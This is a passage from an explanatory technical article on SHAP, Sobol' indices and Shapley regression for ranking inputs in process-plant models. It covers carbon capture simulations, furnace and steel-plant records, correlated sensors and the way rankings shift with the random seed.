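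Other researchers compute attributions for a specific change in the inputs. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) pairs existing rows with altered rows that have the desired prediction, and uses Shapley values to select which inputs to edit. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the path from a present state to a proposed one into small steps. It can split the joint effect of several inputs according to how the model behaves along that path, whereas the ordinary Shapley rule splits it equally.

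For the yield curve, this kind of attribution credits $x$ with +1 for the move from 4 to 5 and −3 for the move from 6 to 7, which is what the operator needed to know. But when only one setting changes, subtracting one model output from the other gives the same answer, so these methods are worth using only when several settings change at once.

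## Carbon capture: ranking the inputs of a simulated plant

The injection moulding experiment covered 77 combinations of settings. An analyst with a computer simulation of a plant can try thousands, set every input freely and go back to check any result. Rabbi (2026), in *Optimizing Carbon Capture Efficiency*, ran 10,000 simulations of a carbon capture plant, trained a model on them, and used SHAP to draw design advice from the model.

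The plant removes carbon dioxide (CO₂) from a power station's flue gas. The gas rises through a tall column, called the absorber, against a falling solution of monoethanolamine (MEA), a chemical that binds CO₂. A second column heats the solution to release the CO₂, and the solution returns to the absorber. The study follows two outputs, the capture efficiency (the percentage of CO₂ removed) and the heat needed per kilogram captured. The second matters because heating is the main running cost.

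### Ten inputs and a ranking

| Input | Lowest | Highest | Share of total mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-to-gas ratio | 2.0 | 6.5 | 46.6% |
| Inlet temperature of the gas (°C) | 30 | 65 | 28.5% |
| MEA concentration (% by weight) | 20 | 40 | 9.9% |
| Reboiler temperature (°C) | 100 | 130 | 4.8% |
| CO₂ left in the returning solution (mol/mol) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 4.3% |
| CO₂ in the flue gas (%) | 10 | 20 | 3.8% |
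| Absorber pressure (bar) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| Gas flow (kg/s) | 80 | 250 | 0.3% |
| Packing height (m) | 10 | 20 | left out |
| Solvent circulation (m³/h) | 100 | 400 | left out |

Rabbi left the last two inputs out of the SHAP analysis because a preliminary screening suggested that they hardly affected capture.

The 10,000 cases came from Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each input's distribution into 10,000 equally likely slices, takes one value from each, and shuffles each input's values separately. Every input covers its whole range, and the shuffling makes the inputs very nearly independent. As in the moulding experiment, the design rules out confounders and operators' reactions, so within the simulation any input that changes the output is a cause of it.

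Some of this independence is physically impossible. In a real plant, the liquid-to-gas ratio is the solvent circulation rate divided by the gas flow, so any two of these quantities determine the third. Rabbi sampled all three separately. The average circulation rate and gas flow give a ratio of about 0.5 by mass, but the sampled ratio averages 4.25. The simulator probably uses the sampled ratio and ignores the circulation rate, which would explain why circulation seemed not to matter.

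The model is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. On 1,500 test cases it explained 97% of the variance in capture efficiency, with a typical (root mean square) error of 1.5 percentage points. According to SHAP, a higher liquid-to-gas ratio raises the predicted capture and hot gas lowers it. Rabbi concludes that a control system can concentrate on the top three inputs, which account for 85% of the total SHAP attribution, and treat the rest as secondary or fixed.

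An optimisation algorithm then searched the model for operating conditions with high capture and low heat use. For at least 85% capture, Rabbi recommends a liquid-to-gas ratio of 3.2, gas no hotter than 50 °C, 25–35% MEA and a reboiler at 110 °C. These settings should need 3.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram of CO₂. For 98% capture, Rabbi recommends a ratio of 6.3, gas at 38–43 °C, 32–40% MEA and a reboiler at 125 °C, which raises the heat needed by 39%, to 4.3 megajoules per kilogram.

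For this advice, Rabbi fixed the other inputs at their averages and justified this by their low SHAP share. But the SHAP values explain only capture efficiency, and an input that barely affects capture can still affect how much heat the plant uses. The CO₂ left in the returning solution is a likely example, since it depends on how thoroughly the plant heats the solution.

The ranking of inputs can change a great deal from one output to another. In *MLP Surrogate Modeling with SHAP Interpretability for CO2 Absorption in Packed Columns*, Machado, da Silva and colleagues (2026) ran 4,000 simulations of an absorber that uses sodium hydroxide instead of MEA. Column diameter ranked last of the five inputs for the share of CO₂ removed, with 7% of the top input's score. For two measures of how fast CO₂ passes between gas and liquid, it ranked second, with 77% and 82% of the top score. They also averaged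 the scores over five outputs to find the most important input overall, but that average means little because one output runs up to 380 in its units and another never exceeds 0.015.

### What a surrogate model adds

Rabbi's XGBoost model is a surrogate, a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulation. The simulator takes about 2.8 seconds per case and the surrogate 1.5 milliseconds, so the roughly 20,000 cases in the optimiser's search would take more than 15 hours with the simulator or half a minute with the surrogate.

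A good surrogate can also greatly reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate importance scores. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tested this on a ten-input model of how a material behaves under load. A surrogate trained on 1,000 runs gave scores that matched those calculated directly from two million runs, while direct calculation from only 1,000 runs was unreliable.

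A SHAP ranking from a surrogate describes the simulator's equations as the surrogate learned them, so it cannot add knowledge of the plant that the simulator lacks. Because those equations come from absorption theory, a faithful surrogate's ranking was bound to agree with that theory, though Rabbi takes the agreement as a sign that the model learned real physics.

The surrogate also adds its own errors. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, warn that accuracy may drop outside the training data, and recommend returning to the full simulator at selected points when necessary. This matters especially after an optimisation, which tends to pick out cases where the surrogate's predictions are too favourable. An error of 1.5 percentage points is half the distance between Rabbi's 95% and 98% targets. Rabbi doesn't report rerunning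 the simulator on the optimiser's 50 recommended cases, which would take less than two and a half minutes in total.

Claims about a real plant have to be checked against measurements, even though rerunning the simulator can settle any claim about the simulator. Rabbi compared the surrogate's predictions with ten operating points from a German pilot plant. The predicted capture was off by 65.6% on average, against the study's limit of 10%, and had a slightly negative correlation with the measurements (−0.23). Rabbi accepts that the model is not yet calibrated to reproduce pilot measurements.

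Rabbi says the pilot conditions lie within the simulated ranges, but the pilot column has 4.2 metres of packing and the shortest simulated column has 10. The pilot plant treats at most 110 kilograms of gas an hour, while the simulated plants treat at least 80 kilograms a second. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the equations suit a full-size plant, and the ranking still has no support from a real one.

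### Why importance depends on the range

Suppose the output changes by $b$ for each unit of an input, and the analyst samples that input evenly over a range of width $w$. As in any linear model, the SHAP value is $b$ times the input's distance from its average. That distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $w/2$, so on average it is $w/4$, and

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=\frac{|b|\,w}{4}.$$

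An input with an effect of 2 per unit and a range of width 10 scores 5. An input with an effect of 10 per unit and a range of width 1 scores only 2.5, even though its effect per unit is five times as strong.

For other distributions, the standard deviation replaces the width. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, also show that when a model's output is a probability, even the SHAP value for a single row depends on how widely the inputs vary.

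The carbon capture ranking depends heavily on the sampled range. The average predicted capture rises from about 76% at a liquid-to-gas ratio of 2.0 to 97% at about 4.5, then levels off just below 98%. If Rabbi had sampled only ratios above 4.5, the ratio would probably have ranked well below inlet temperature.

Temperature ranks first in Rabbi's own sensitivity test. With the other inputs at their averages, raising the inlet temperature from 30% below its average to 30% above it changed the predicted capture by 21 percentage points, compared with 11 for the liquid-to-gas ratio. Rabbi reads this as confirming the SHAP ranking, although SHAP put the ratio first and temperature second. Part of the reason for the difference is that a 30% change in each direction covers about 77% of the sampled temperature range but only 57% of the range for the ratio. Percentages are also a poor way to vary a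 Celsius temperature, because the size of the change depends on the temperature scale. Thirty percent of 45 °C is about 14 degrees, but 30% of the same temperature in kelvin, 318 K, is about 95 degrees.

An earlier study of the sodium hydroxide absorber found that varying the CO₂ concentration between 2,000 and 4,000 parts per million made no significant difference. Machado and colleagues sampled a range 6.5 times as wide, from 2,000 to 15,000, and concentration ranked second for the share of CO₂ removed.

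Gas flow ranked first in Machado and colleagues' study and last among Rabbi's eight inputs. Machado and colleagues varied it tenfold and Rabbi only about threefold, but the choice of other inputs probably explains more of the difference in rank. Rabbi's model has the liquid-to-gas ratio as a separate input, so changing gas flow at a fixed ratio also changes solvent flow in proportion. In Machado and colleagues' sodium hydroxide model, more gas at a fixed solvent feed means less solvent for each unit of gas.

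Reporting two scores is one way to show this. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) separates an input's impact, based on the size of the response across the input's range, from its importance, which also weights the response by how often each value occurs. Impact still depends on the endpoints of that range, but not on how the data are spread between them.

### Variables held constant in plant records

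An analyst with a simulator can choose the input ranges, whereas in plant records they depend on how people ran the plant. Suppose a cooler keeps the flue gas between 38 and 43 °C, as Rabbi recommends for 98% capture. The predicted capture hardly changes within those limits, so the SHAP values for inlet temperature would be close to zero on every row. Yet according to the same model, capture would fall from about 96% to 78% if the cooler failed and the gas reached 53 °C.

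A model trained only on that plant's records could not predict the fall. When an input barely moves, random variation in the outcome hides its effect, and a tree-based model may never use that input. Scaling up the SHAP values to allow for the narrow range wouldn't help, because the model never learned the effect. The problem is common in plants because engineers install feedback controllers to hold important variables steady.

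Bar charts in plant studies would be much more useful if they showed each input's range next to its bar. A short bar is some evidence of a weak effect if the input varied widely, but it is no evidence either way if the input hardly varied.

### Variance-based sensitivity analysis

Engineers were ranking the inputs of simulators before SHAP existed. The standard numerical tools, according to *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017), are the Sobol' indices, which divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index of input $i$ is

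$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr)}.$$

To calculate the first-order Sobol index of input $i$, the analyst holds $i$ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of $i$. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input, so if it is larger than the first-order index, the input interacts with others.

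Sobol' indices can also show interactions separately, unlike a SHAP bar chart. In the material model that Francom and Nachtsheim studied, one input accounts for about 70% of the variance by itself, and its interactions with two other inputs account for a further 6% and 3%. However, SHAP gives a signed value for every case, which a Sobol' index cannot do.

An input's share of variance can differ from its share of SHAP because variance depends on the square of $bw$. The two linear inputs that scored 5 and 2.5 have SHAP shares of 67% and 33%, but variance shares of 80% and 20%. Rabbi's abstract states that the top three inputs explain 85% of the variation in efficiency, but that figure is their share of mean absolute SHAP. If the effects were additive and had similar shapes, squaring the SHAP shares would put the top three at about 98% of the variance, with 69% from the liquid-to-gas ratio alone.

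Sobol' indices depend on the sampled range as much as SHAP attributions do. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) points out that the user has to specify the input distributions, and that the indices are useful only if they are robust to changes in those distributions. An analyst with a simulator or an accurate surrogate can check this by recalculating the ranking for several plausible ranges, as Rabbi could have done with SHAP.

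Shapley effects combine the two approaches by applying Shapley's rule to the variance explained by each group of inputs. They are never negative and add up to the total variance. When the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total Sobol' indices. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Sobol' indices only for independent inputs and list Shapley effects among the methods that also allow dependent ones. But *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that Shapley effects cannot distinguish an interaction between two inputs from a dependence between them.

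## Correlated inputs: a worked example and a carbide furnace

The moulding experiment and the carbon capture simulation kept their inputs uncorrelated by design, but inputs in plant records are usually correlated. More fuel makes a furnace hotter, a higher production rate raises every feed at once, and two thermometers in the same vessel give nearly the same reading. When inputs are correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP can give very different values for the same prediction.

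### Two temperature sensors

Suppose a furnace has two temperature sensors with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both readings follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is $r$. A model uses only the first sensor:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1.$$

With two inputs there are only two orders of arrival, so Shapley's formula becomes

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

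and the formula for $\phi_2$ is the same with the sensors exchanged. Three of the four values of $v$ are the same in both versions of SHAP. With no reading known, the expected prediction is 0. With sensor 1 known, it is $x_1$, whether or not sensor 2 is known too. The versions differ only in $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction when sensor 2 is known and sensor 1 is not.

Marginal SHAP fills in sensor 1 from the background data without regard to sensor 2, so $v(\{2\})=0$ and

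$$\phi_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_1=x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0.$$

Conditional SHAP fills in the values of sensor 1 that are typical for the known reading of sensor 2. For normal variables, the average of those values is the mean of sensor 1 plus the covariance divided by the variance of sensor 2, times the distance of $x_2$ from its mean. Here that is simply $r x_2$, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12(x_1-rx_2)=x_1-\frac{r x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12 r x_2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

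With both readings at 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the prediction is 1 and the two versions divide it as follows:

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 (used by the model) | 1 | 0.55 |
| Sensor 2 (not used) | 0 | 0.45 |

A bar chart over many rows would show bars of about 0.80 and 0 for marginal SHAP, and 0.50 and 0.36 for conditional SHAP.

Both divisions are correct, but they measure different things. Marginal SHAP reflects the fact that the prediction would stay the same if a technician unplugged sensor 2. Conditional SHAP reflects how much the reading would help an operator who could see only sensor 2 and had to guess the prediction. The conditional values can look odd on single rows. With $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the prediction is average, yet sensor 1 gets −0.45 and sensor 2 gets +0.45. This is because, given the high reading on sensor 2, the expected reading on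 sensor 1 is 0.9, so a reading of 0 counts as low.

Another model that averages the two sensors makes predictions close to those of the first model, because the sensors usually agree. When both read 1, marginal and conditional SHAP each give both sensors 0.5. The marginal value of sensor 2 has therefore risen from 0 to 0.5, while its conditional value has risen only from 0.45 to 0.5. Marginal SHAP is more sensitive to which of two similar sensors a model uses, and retraining the model can change which one it uses.

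For any linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the same steps give the conditional value

$$\phi_1=w_1x_1+\frac r2\,(w_2x_1-w_1x_2).$$

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use a three-input model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 and explain the row where every input is 1. If the inputs are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If the last two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the formula gives them SHAP values of 2.495 and 2.505, which are nearly equal even though their coefficients are 2 and 3.

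### Full fuel in a cold furnace

Marginal SHAP runs the model on rows that mix values from different observations, and many of these rows are unrealistic when inputs are correlated. When sensor 1 reads 2, sensor 2 usually reads between about 0.9 and 2.7, but marginal SHAP may pair that 2 with a −1 from another row. This is harmless for a model that ignores sensor 2, but can be a serious problem for a flexible model that uses both inputs.

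Consider a furnace that has only ever run in two states, low fuel with a cold furnace and full fuel with a hot one, each half the time. A model correctly predicts energy use of 100 units in the cold state and 140 in the hot one. Nothing in the records shows what it should predict for full fuel in a cold furnace or low fuel in a hot one, so call those predictions $p$ and $q$. For a row with full fuel and a hot furnace, marginal SHAP gives

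$$\phi_{\text{fuel}}=10+\frac{p-q}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{temperature}}=10-\frac{p-q}{4}.$$

| What the model learned | $p$ | $q$ | Fuel | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fuel matters | 140 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Only temperature matters | 100 | 140 | 0 | 20 |
| Each accounts for half | 120 | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| Full fuel in a cold furnace is very costly | 200 | 100 | 35 | −15 |

All four models make the same predictions on every row the plant has produced. They would also get the same score on held-out data, since those rows come from the same two states. The split between fuel and temperature depends entirely on $p$ and $q$, which are extrapolations. Conditional SHAP does not use $p$ or $q$, so it gives 10 and 10 for all four models and cannot reveal that one of them ignores temperature.

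Calculated columns make the problem unavoidable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3=x_1x_2$. To find the expected prediction when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known, marginal SHAP fills in $x_3$ from other rows, so $x_3$ almost never equals $x_1x_2$. A plant dataset with two flows and their ratio has the same problem.

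Kumar and colleagues also describe how Slack and others exploited this weakness deliberately. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic rows but behaved differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair. Process engineers are unlikely to face such sabotage, but an ordinary model can behave strangely on artificial rows by accident. Shuffling an input to measure its importance also creates impossible rows, so it is a less reliable check on SHAP when inputs are correlated.

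### The case for each version

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional SHAP in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They think $v(S)$ should be the best guess of the prediction given only the inputs in $S$, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Lundberg and Lee's original paper defined SHAP values this way and treated the marginal calculation as an approximation.

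Aas and colleagues tested that approximation on simulated data. With three normally distributed inputs and a linear model, KernelSHAP did worse than all of their conditional estimators once the correlation passed 0.05. With ten skewed inputs and a tree-based model, its average error was 1.18 per SHAP value, against 0.20 for their best method. They also compared the methods on a mortgage-default model with 28 inputs. For one customer, the group of related inputs that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

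Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. In their example, which is close to the two-sensor case, two on-off inputs always agree and the model uses only one. Conditional SHAP gives the unused input a value of plus or minus one quarter. A nonzero conditional SHAP value therefore does not prove that the model uses an input, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

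They also ran experiments, including one on smartphone sensor data, and marginal SHAP scored better. But they used linear models and defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP for a linear model. Aas and colleagues had measured errors from the exact conditional values. Because each group scored the methods against its own definition, the experiments show how accurately the software estimates a chosen quantity, but not which quantity to choose.

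Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee themselves, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They illustrate this with two applications.

One model predicts whether people will default on a loan. Chen and colleagues ranked the inputs for each applicant, then set the highest-ranked ones to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, as they partly acknowledge, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting an input to its average. Still, it confirms that marginal SHAP is the right version for someone who wants to change a model's output.

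The other application is more informative because the correct answer was known independently of SHAP. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and so tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs. Conditional SHAP rankings recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP rankings did, because conditional SHAP gave some credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect, so its ranking is a list of candidates for testing.

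Elastic net, a regression method that spreads weight over correlated inputs, gave a similar benefit when combined with marginal SHAP, recovering more of the true genes. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Choosing by purpose seems right to me as a rule for models, and it carries over to plants fairly directly.

An engineer needs marginal SHAP to find out what happens to a model's predictions if an instrument fails. When choosing variables for a plant trial, the engineer would do better with conditional SHAP, which is less likely to leave out a real cause just because the model relied on a variable correlated with it.

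### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues reject both versions as general measures of importance, marginal SHAP because it uses impossible rows and conditional SHAP because its result depends on which columns the analyst chooses.

Suppose the plant's database in the two-sensor example stores sensor 2 under two names, and the analyst includes both columns. The model still uses only sensor 1, both sensors read 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Sensor 1 contributes 1 if it is added first, which now happens in a third of the orderings, and 0.1 otherwise. Its conditional SHAP value drops from 0.55 to 0.40, and the two copies of sensor 2 get 0.30 each. Sensor 2 now has a combined 0.60, more than the only sensor the model uses. Marginal SHAP still gives sensor 1 the full value of 1.

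Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received conditional credit and the other inputs received less. They point out that this can help detect whether a model relies indirectly on something its designers deliberately left out.

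Another objection applies even when the inputs are independent, because Shapley's rule splits interactions equally. If a model multiplies two inputs that each average zero, and their values are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and SHAP attributes 0.5 to each input.

These are good reasons not to treat a SHAP ranking as a general measure of importance. They are weaker reasons not to use SHAP to answer a specific question about a model, and Kumar and colleagues accept its use in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

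### What the software computes

KernelSHAP computes marginal values. For tree-based models, according to the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer defaults to an "auto" setting, introduced in version 0.47, which computes marginal values if the analyst provides background data and path-dependent values otherwise. An analyst who passes in only the model therefore gets path-dependent values, possibly without realising it. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows of background data.

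Researchers disagree about what the path-dependent values measure. Kumar and colleagues class them as conditional. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the calculation implicitly treats the inputs on which a tree splits as independent of the others. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the values estimate neither the marginal nor the conditional version, even with very large datasets. It also constructs two trees that compute the same function but whose path-dependent values rank the inputs differently.

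In a small example, a model predicts 10 extra units of heat loss when dampers A and B are both open, and none otherwise. In the training data, both are open in 40% of rows, both are closed in 40%, and each is open alone in 10%. One decision tree splits on A first and then, if A is open, on B. Another splits on B first and then, if B is open, on A. Both trees fit the data equally well.

To find the expected prediction when only A is known to be open, the path-dependent method follows the tree. In the tree that starts with A, it goes down the "A open" branch, where B is open in 80% of the training rows, and gets 8. When only B is known to be open, it must first average over A, which is open in half of all rows, and gets 5. The tree that starts with B reverses these numbers. For a row with both dampers open, the SHAP values are:

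| Method | Damper A | Damper B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree starts with A | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree starts with B | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Marginal, either tree | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional, either tree | 3 | 3 |

The path-dependent ranking depends on the order of the tree's splits, although the predictions do not. Aas and colleagues also found that path-dependent values were about as far from the exact conditional values as KernelSHAP's, and sometimes further. For correlated plant data, supplying background data and reporting marginal values is safer than relying on the path-dependent mode.

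### Estimating conditional values

Conditional SHAP is harder to compute because the analyst must estimate how the absent inputs behave for every subset of known ones. Aas and colleagues offer several methods in their software package, shapr. The simplest assumes that all the inputs are normally distributed and uses the same kind of formula as the two-sensor example. Another weights each training row by how closely it matches the known inputs, then averages the predictions using those weights. This works well when few inputs are known, but close matches become scarce as more become known. Aas and colleagues therefore got their best results by using matching for small subsets and the normal formula for large ones.

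Recent methods aim to make these estimates easier or more reliable. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models already trained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. *RelShap* (2026) deals with inputs linked by a known relation, such as a column calculated from another. If $x_1$ determines $x_2$ but not the reverse, then in a linear model half of the marginal SHAP value of $x_2$ moves to $x_1$. The method avoids some impossible rows, but the analyst has to specify which input determines which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) is a method for inferring these directions from the data.

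Conditional rankings also need error bars. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) estimates the error from using only a sample of subsets, but not the error in the estimated relations between inputs, which may well be larger. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), neither shapr nor a newer package, xplainfi, provides confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importance. An engineer therefore has no standard way to tell whether the order of two conditional bars of similar length reflects more than estimation error.

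### Refitting the model for every subset

A third approach, Shapley regression, avoids filling in absent inputs by training a separate model on each subset of inputs. Each model's accuracy, usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, serves as $v(S)$. Kumar and colleagues trace the idea to work on linear regression from 1987 and 2001, before SHAP.

In the two-sensor example, suppose the real outcome equals $x_1$. A model trained on sensor 1 explains all of the variance, and a model trained on sensor 2 explains $r^2$ of it, or 81% when the correlation is 0.9. Adding sensor 2 to sensor 1 gains nothing. The shares are

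$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(1-0.81)=0.595,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.81)+\tfrac12(0)=0.405.$$

Every model uses only input combinations that the plant has produced, so the method needs no impossible rows. Unlike ordinary SHAP, it also uses the measured outcomes, so it can show whether an input helps prediction. However, it does not explain any particular model or any single row, and the number of models doubles with each additional input. Like conditional SHAP, it gives credit to a sensor that merely tracks the one that matters.

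Liu and Aldrich (2022), in *Assessing the Influence of Operational Variables on Process Performance in Metallurgical Plants*, tested a shortcut. Shapley's formula gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, so they kept only the models with one input, all inputs, or all but one. For $M$ inputs, the approximate score is

$$\phi_i\approx\frac1M\,R^2(\{i\})+\frac1M\bigl[R^2(\text{all})-R^2(\text{all but }i)\bigr].$$

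With nine inputs, this takes 19 models instead of 511. The scores no longer add up to the full $R^2$, but the analyst can rescale them.

Liu and Aldrich compared the full and approximate Shapley scores with two standard measures for random forests. Permutation importance is the shuffling check, and impurity importance adds up how much the forest's splits on an input reduce the prediction error. On simulated data with three inputs, all four measures identified the most important input. When the other two inputs were uncorrelated, permutation and impurity importance distinguished them, but the Shapley scores for both inputs were close to zero. When those two had a correlation of 0.9, only permutation importance distinguished them.

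### The carbide furnace

Liu and Aldrich then analysed 240 daily records, from eight months of production, for an industrial furnace that makes calcium carbide from lime and carbon. There were nine inputs: furnace load, specific energy consumption, electrode resistance, the consumption of lime, charcoal, coke and anthracite, and the percentages of underburnt and overburnt lime. A random forest explained 96% of the variance in throughput.

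Several inputs overlap heavily. Furnace load and lime consumption have a correlation of 0.935. The variance inflation factor measures how well the other inputs predict a given input:

$$\mathrm{VIF}_i=\frac{1}{1-R_i^2},$$

where $R_i^2$ is the share of input $i$'s variance that the others explain in a linear regression. Lime has a factor of 14.5, so the other inputs explain about 93% of its variance. For load the factor is 9.68, or about 90%.

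All four measures rank load and lime in the top two. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every measure used the same 240 days, on which the two variables rarely moved separately. Lime consumption is also nearly a measurement of throughput, since each tonne of pure calcium carbide takes about 0.87 tonnes of lime. It would predict production well even if another variable, such as the available power, determined the production rate and the operators fed lime to match.

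Both Shapley scores ranked charcoal third, while permutation and impurity importance ranked energy consumption third. The full Shapley method attributed about 12% of the variance in throughput to charcoal. Correlation probably explains much of the difference in ranking. Charcoal has a variance inflation factor of 5.93, so a model trained on charcoal alone can capture information about the other inputs, and Shapley regression counts that information toward charcoal's score. Energy consumption has a factor of only 1.26, so when the analyst shuffles its values, the forest cannot easily recover the lost information from the other inputs.

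No importance measure can recover information that the records lack. Load accounts for about 87% of the variance in lime consumption, which leaves little independent variation for estimating lime's separate effect. The analyst could examine the days when load and lime diverged, or combine the two into one input. A short trial that changed the proportion of lime at a constant load would be much more informative.

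### Energy use in a steel plant

The last dataset in Liu and Aldrich's study is much larger, with 35,040 records of energy use at a South Korean steel plant. The nine inputs include carbon dioxide emissions, several electrical measurements, the time of day and the type of load. A random forest explained 99.8% of the variance in energy use.

All four measures ranked carbon dioxide first and lagging reactive power second. (Reactive power flows back and forth between the supply and equipment such as motors without doing useful work.) The approximate Shapley scores gave the same ranking as the full ones. The methods differed on the lower-ranked inputs. In Liu and Aldrich's table of ranks, load type is third by permutation and impurity importance and fifth by the Shapley scores. It is last in an earlier analysis with Boruta, a method that compares each input with shuffled copies.

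The top of the ranking has a simpler explanation than any of these methods provide. Using energy causes carbon dioxide emissions, so emissions predict energy use without driving it. The Shapley scores put the lagging power factor third, and the power factor is by definition a function of energy $E$ and reactive power $Q$:

$$\text{power factor}=\frac{E}{\sqrt{E^2+Q^2}}.$$

Anyone who knows the power factor and the reactive power can largely work out the energy use by arithmetic. The Shapley ranking assigned about 67% of the variance to the three inputs together, yet an analyst can learn almost nothing from them about how to save energy. More data would not help, since the same relations would hold in a million rows. The analyst would have to remove these inputs and refit the model to find out how much the remaining ones, such as load type and time of day, can explain.

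## Retraining: rankings that change with the random seed

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as load and lime do in the carbide furnace, a model can rely mainly on either one and predict about equally well. Which one it relies on often depends on random choices that most training software makes, such as which rows and columns each tree may use. A number called the random seed fixes those choices. Retraining a model on the same records with a new seed may give the same accuracy but a different SHAP ranking, even though TreeSHAP is exact for both models. Most plant studies report a single model, so their readers cannot tell how much of the ranking came from the seed.

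### How boosting favours one of two similar inputs

Boosted models such as XGBoost fit each tree to the errors of the earlier ones, so an early choice between similar inputs affects all the later trees. Suppose inputs $A$ and $B$ both have variance 1, their correlation is $r$, and the outcome is $A+B$, so they matter equally. To keep the algebra short, let each step fit a straight line in one input instead of a tree. At the start, both inputs have a covariance of $1+r$ with the outcome. Say the software breaks the tie in favour of $A$. It fits a slope of $1+r$ and multiplies it by a learning rate $\eta$, which keeps each step small. The covariances with the remaining error are then

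$$A:\;(1+r)(1-\eta),\qquad B:\;(1+r)(1-\eta r).$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, $A$ keeps 90% of its original signal after the first step and $B$ keeps 91%. Although the model has not used $B$, $B$ has lost almost as much signal as $A$ because the first step removed part of the signal they share.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the input a boosted model uses first ends up with more than its share of the importance. The algebra above does not produce that result by itself, because $B$ is slightly ahead after the first step, so straight-line steps would alternate between the two inputs. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest three reasons why real trees behave differently. Trees split at thresholds, the first split in a deep tree affects which later splits are useful, and column sampling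 can give one input an early lead by chance.

Their evidence for the bias is experimental, as they do not derive it from these properties. In a simulated group of five equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the top input's share of the group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single model. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

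### How well rankings repeat

Caraker and colleagues then repeated whole analyses 50 times and compared the rankings. Their stability score is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The simulated data had 5,000 rows and 50 inputs in ten groups of five, with correlation only inside the groups. They compared four approaches:

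- the best of 30 tuned models, which is close to normal practice;
- one large model of about 15,000 trees;
- an average of SHAP values over 30 models that differ only in their seeds;
- DASH, their own method, which trains 200 models with varied training options, keeps the accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different inputs, and averages their SHAP values.

| Data | Best single model | One large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
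|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated with curves and interactions, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer, 30 inputs | 0.376 | – | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors, 81 inputs | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
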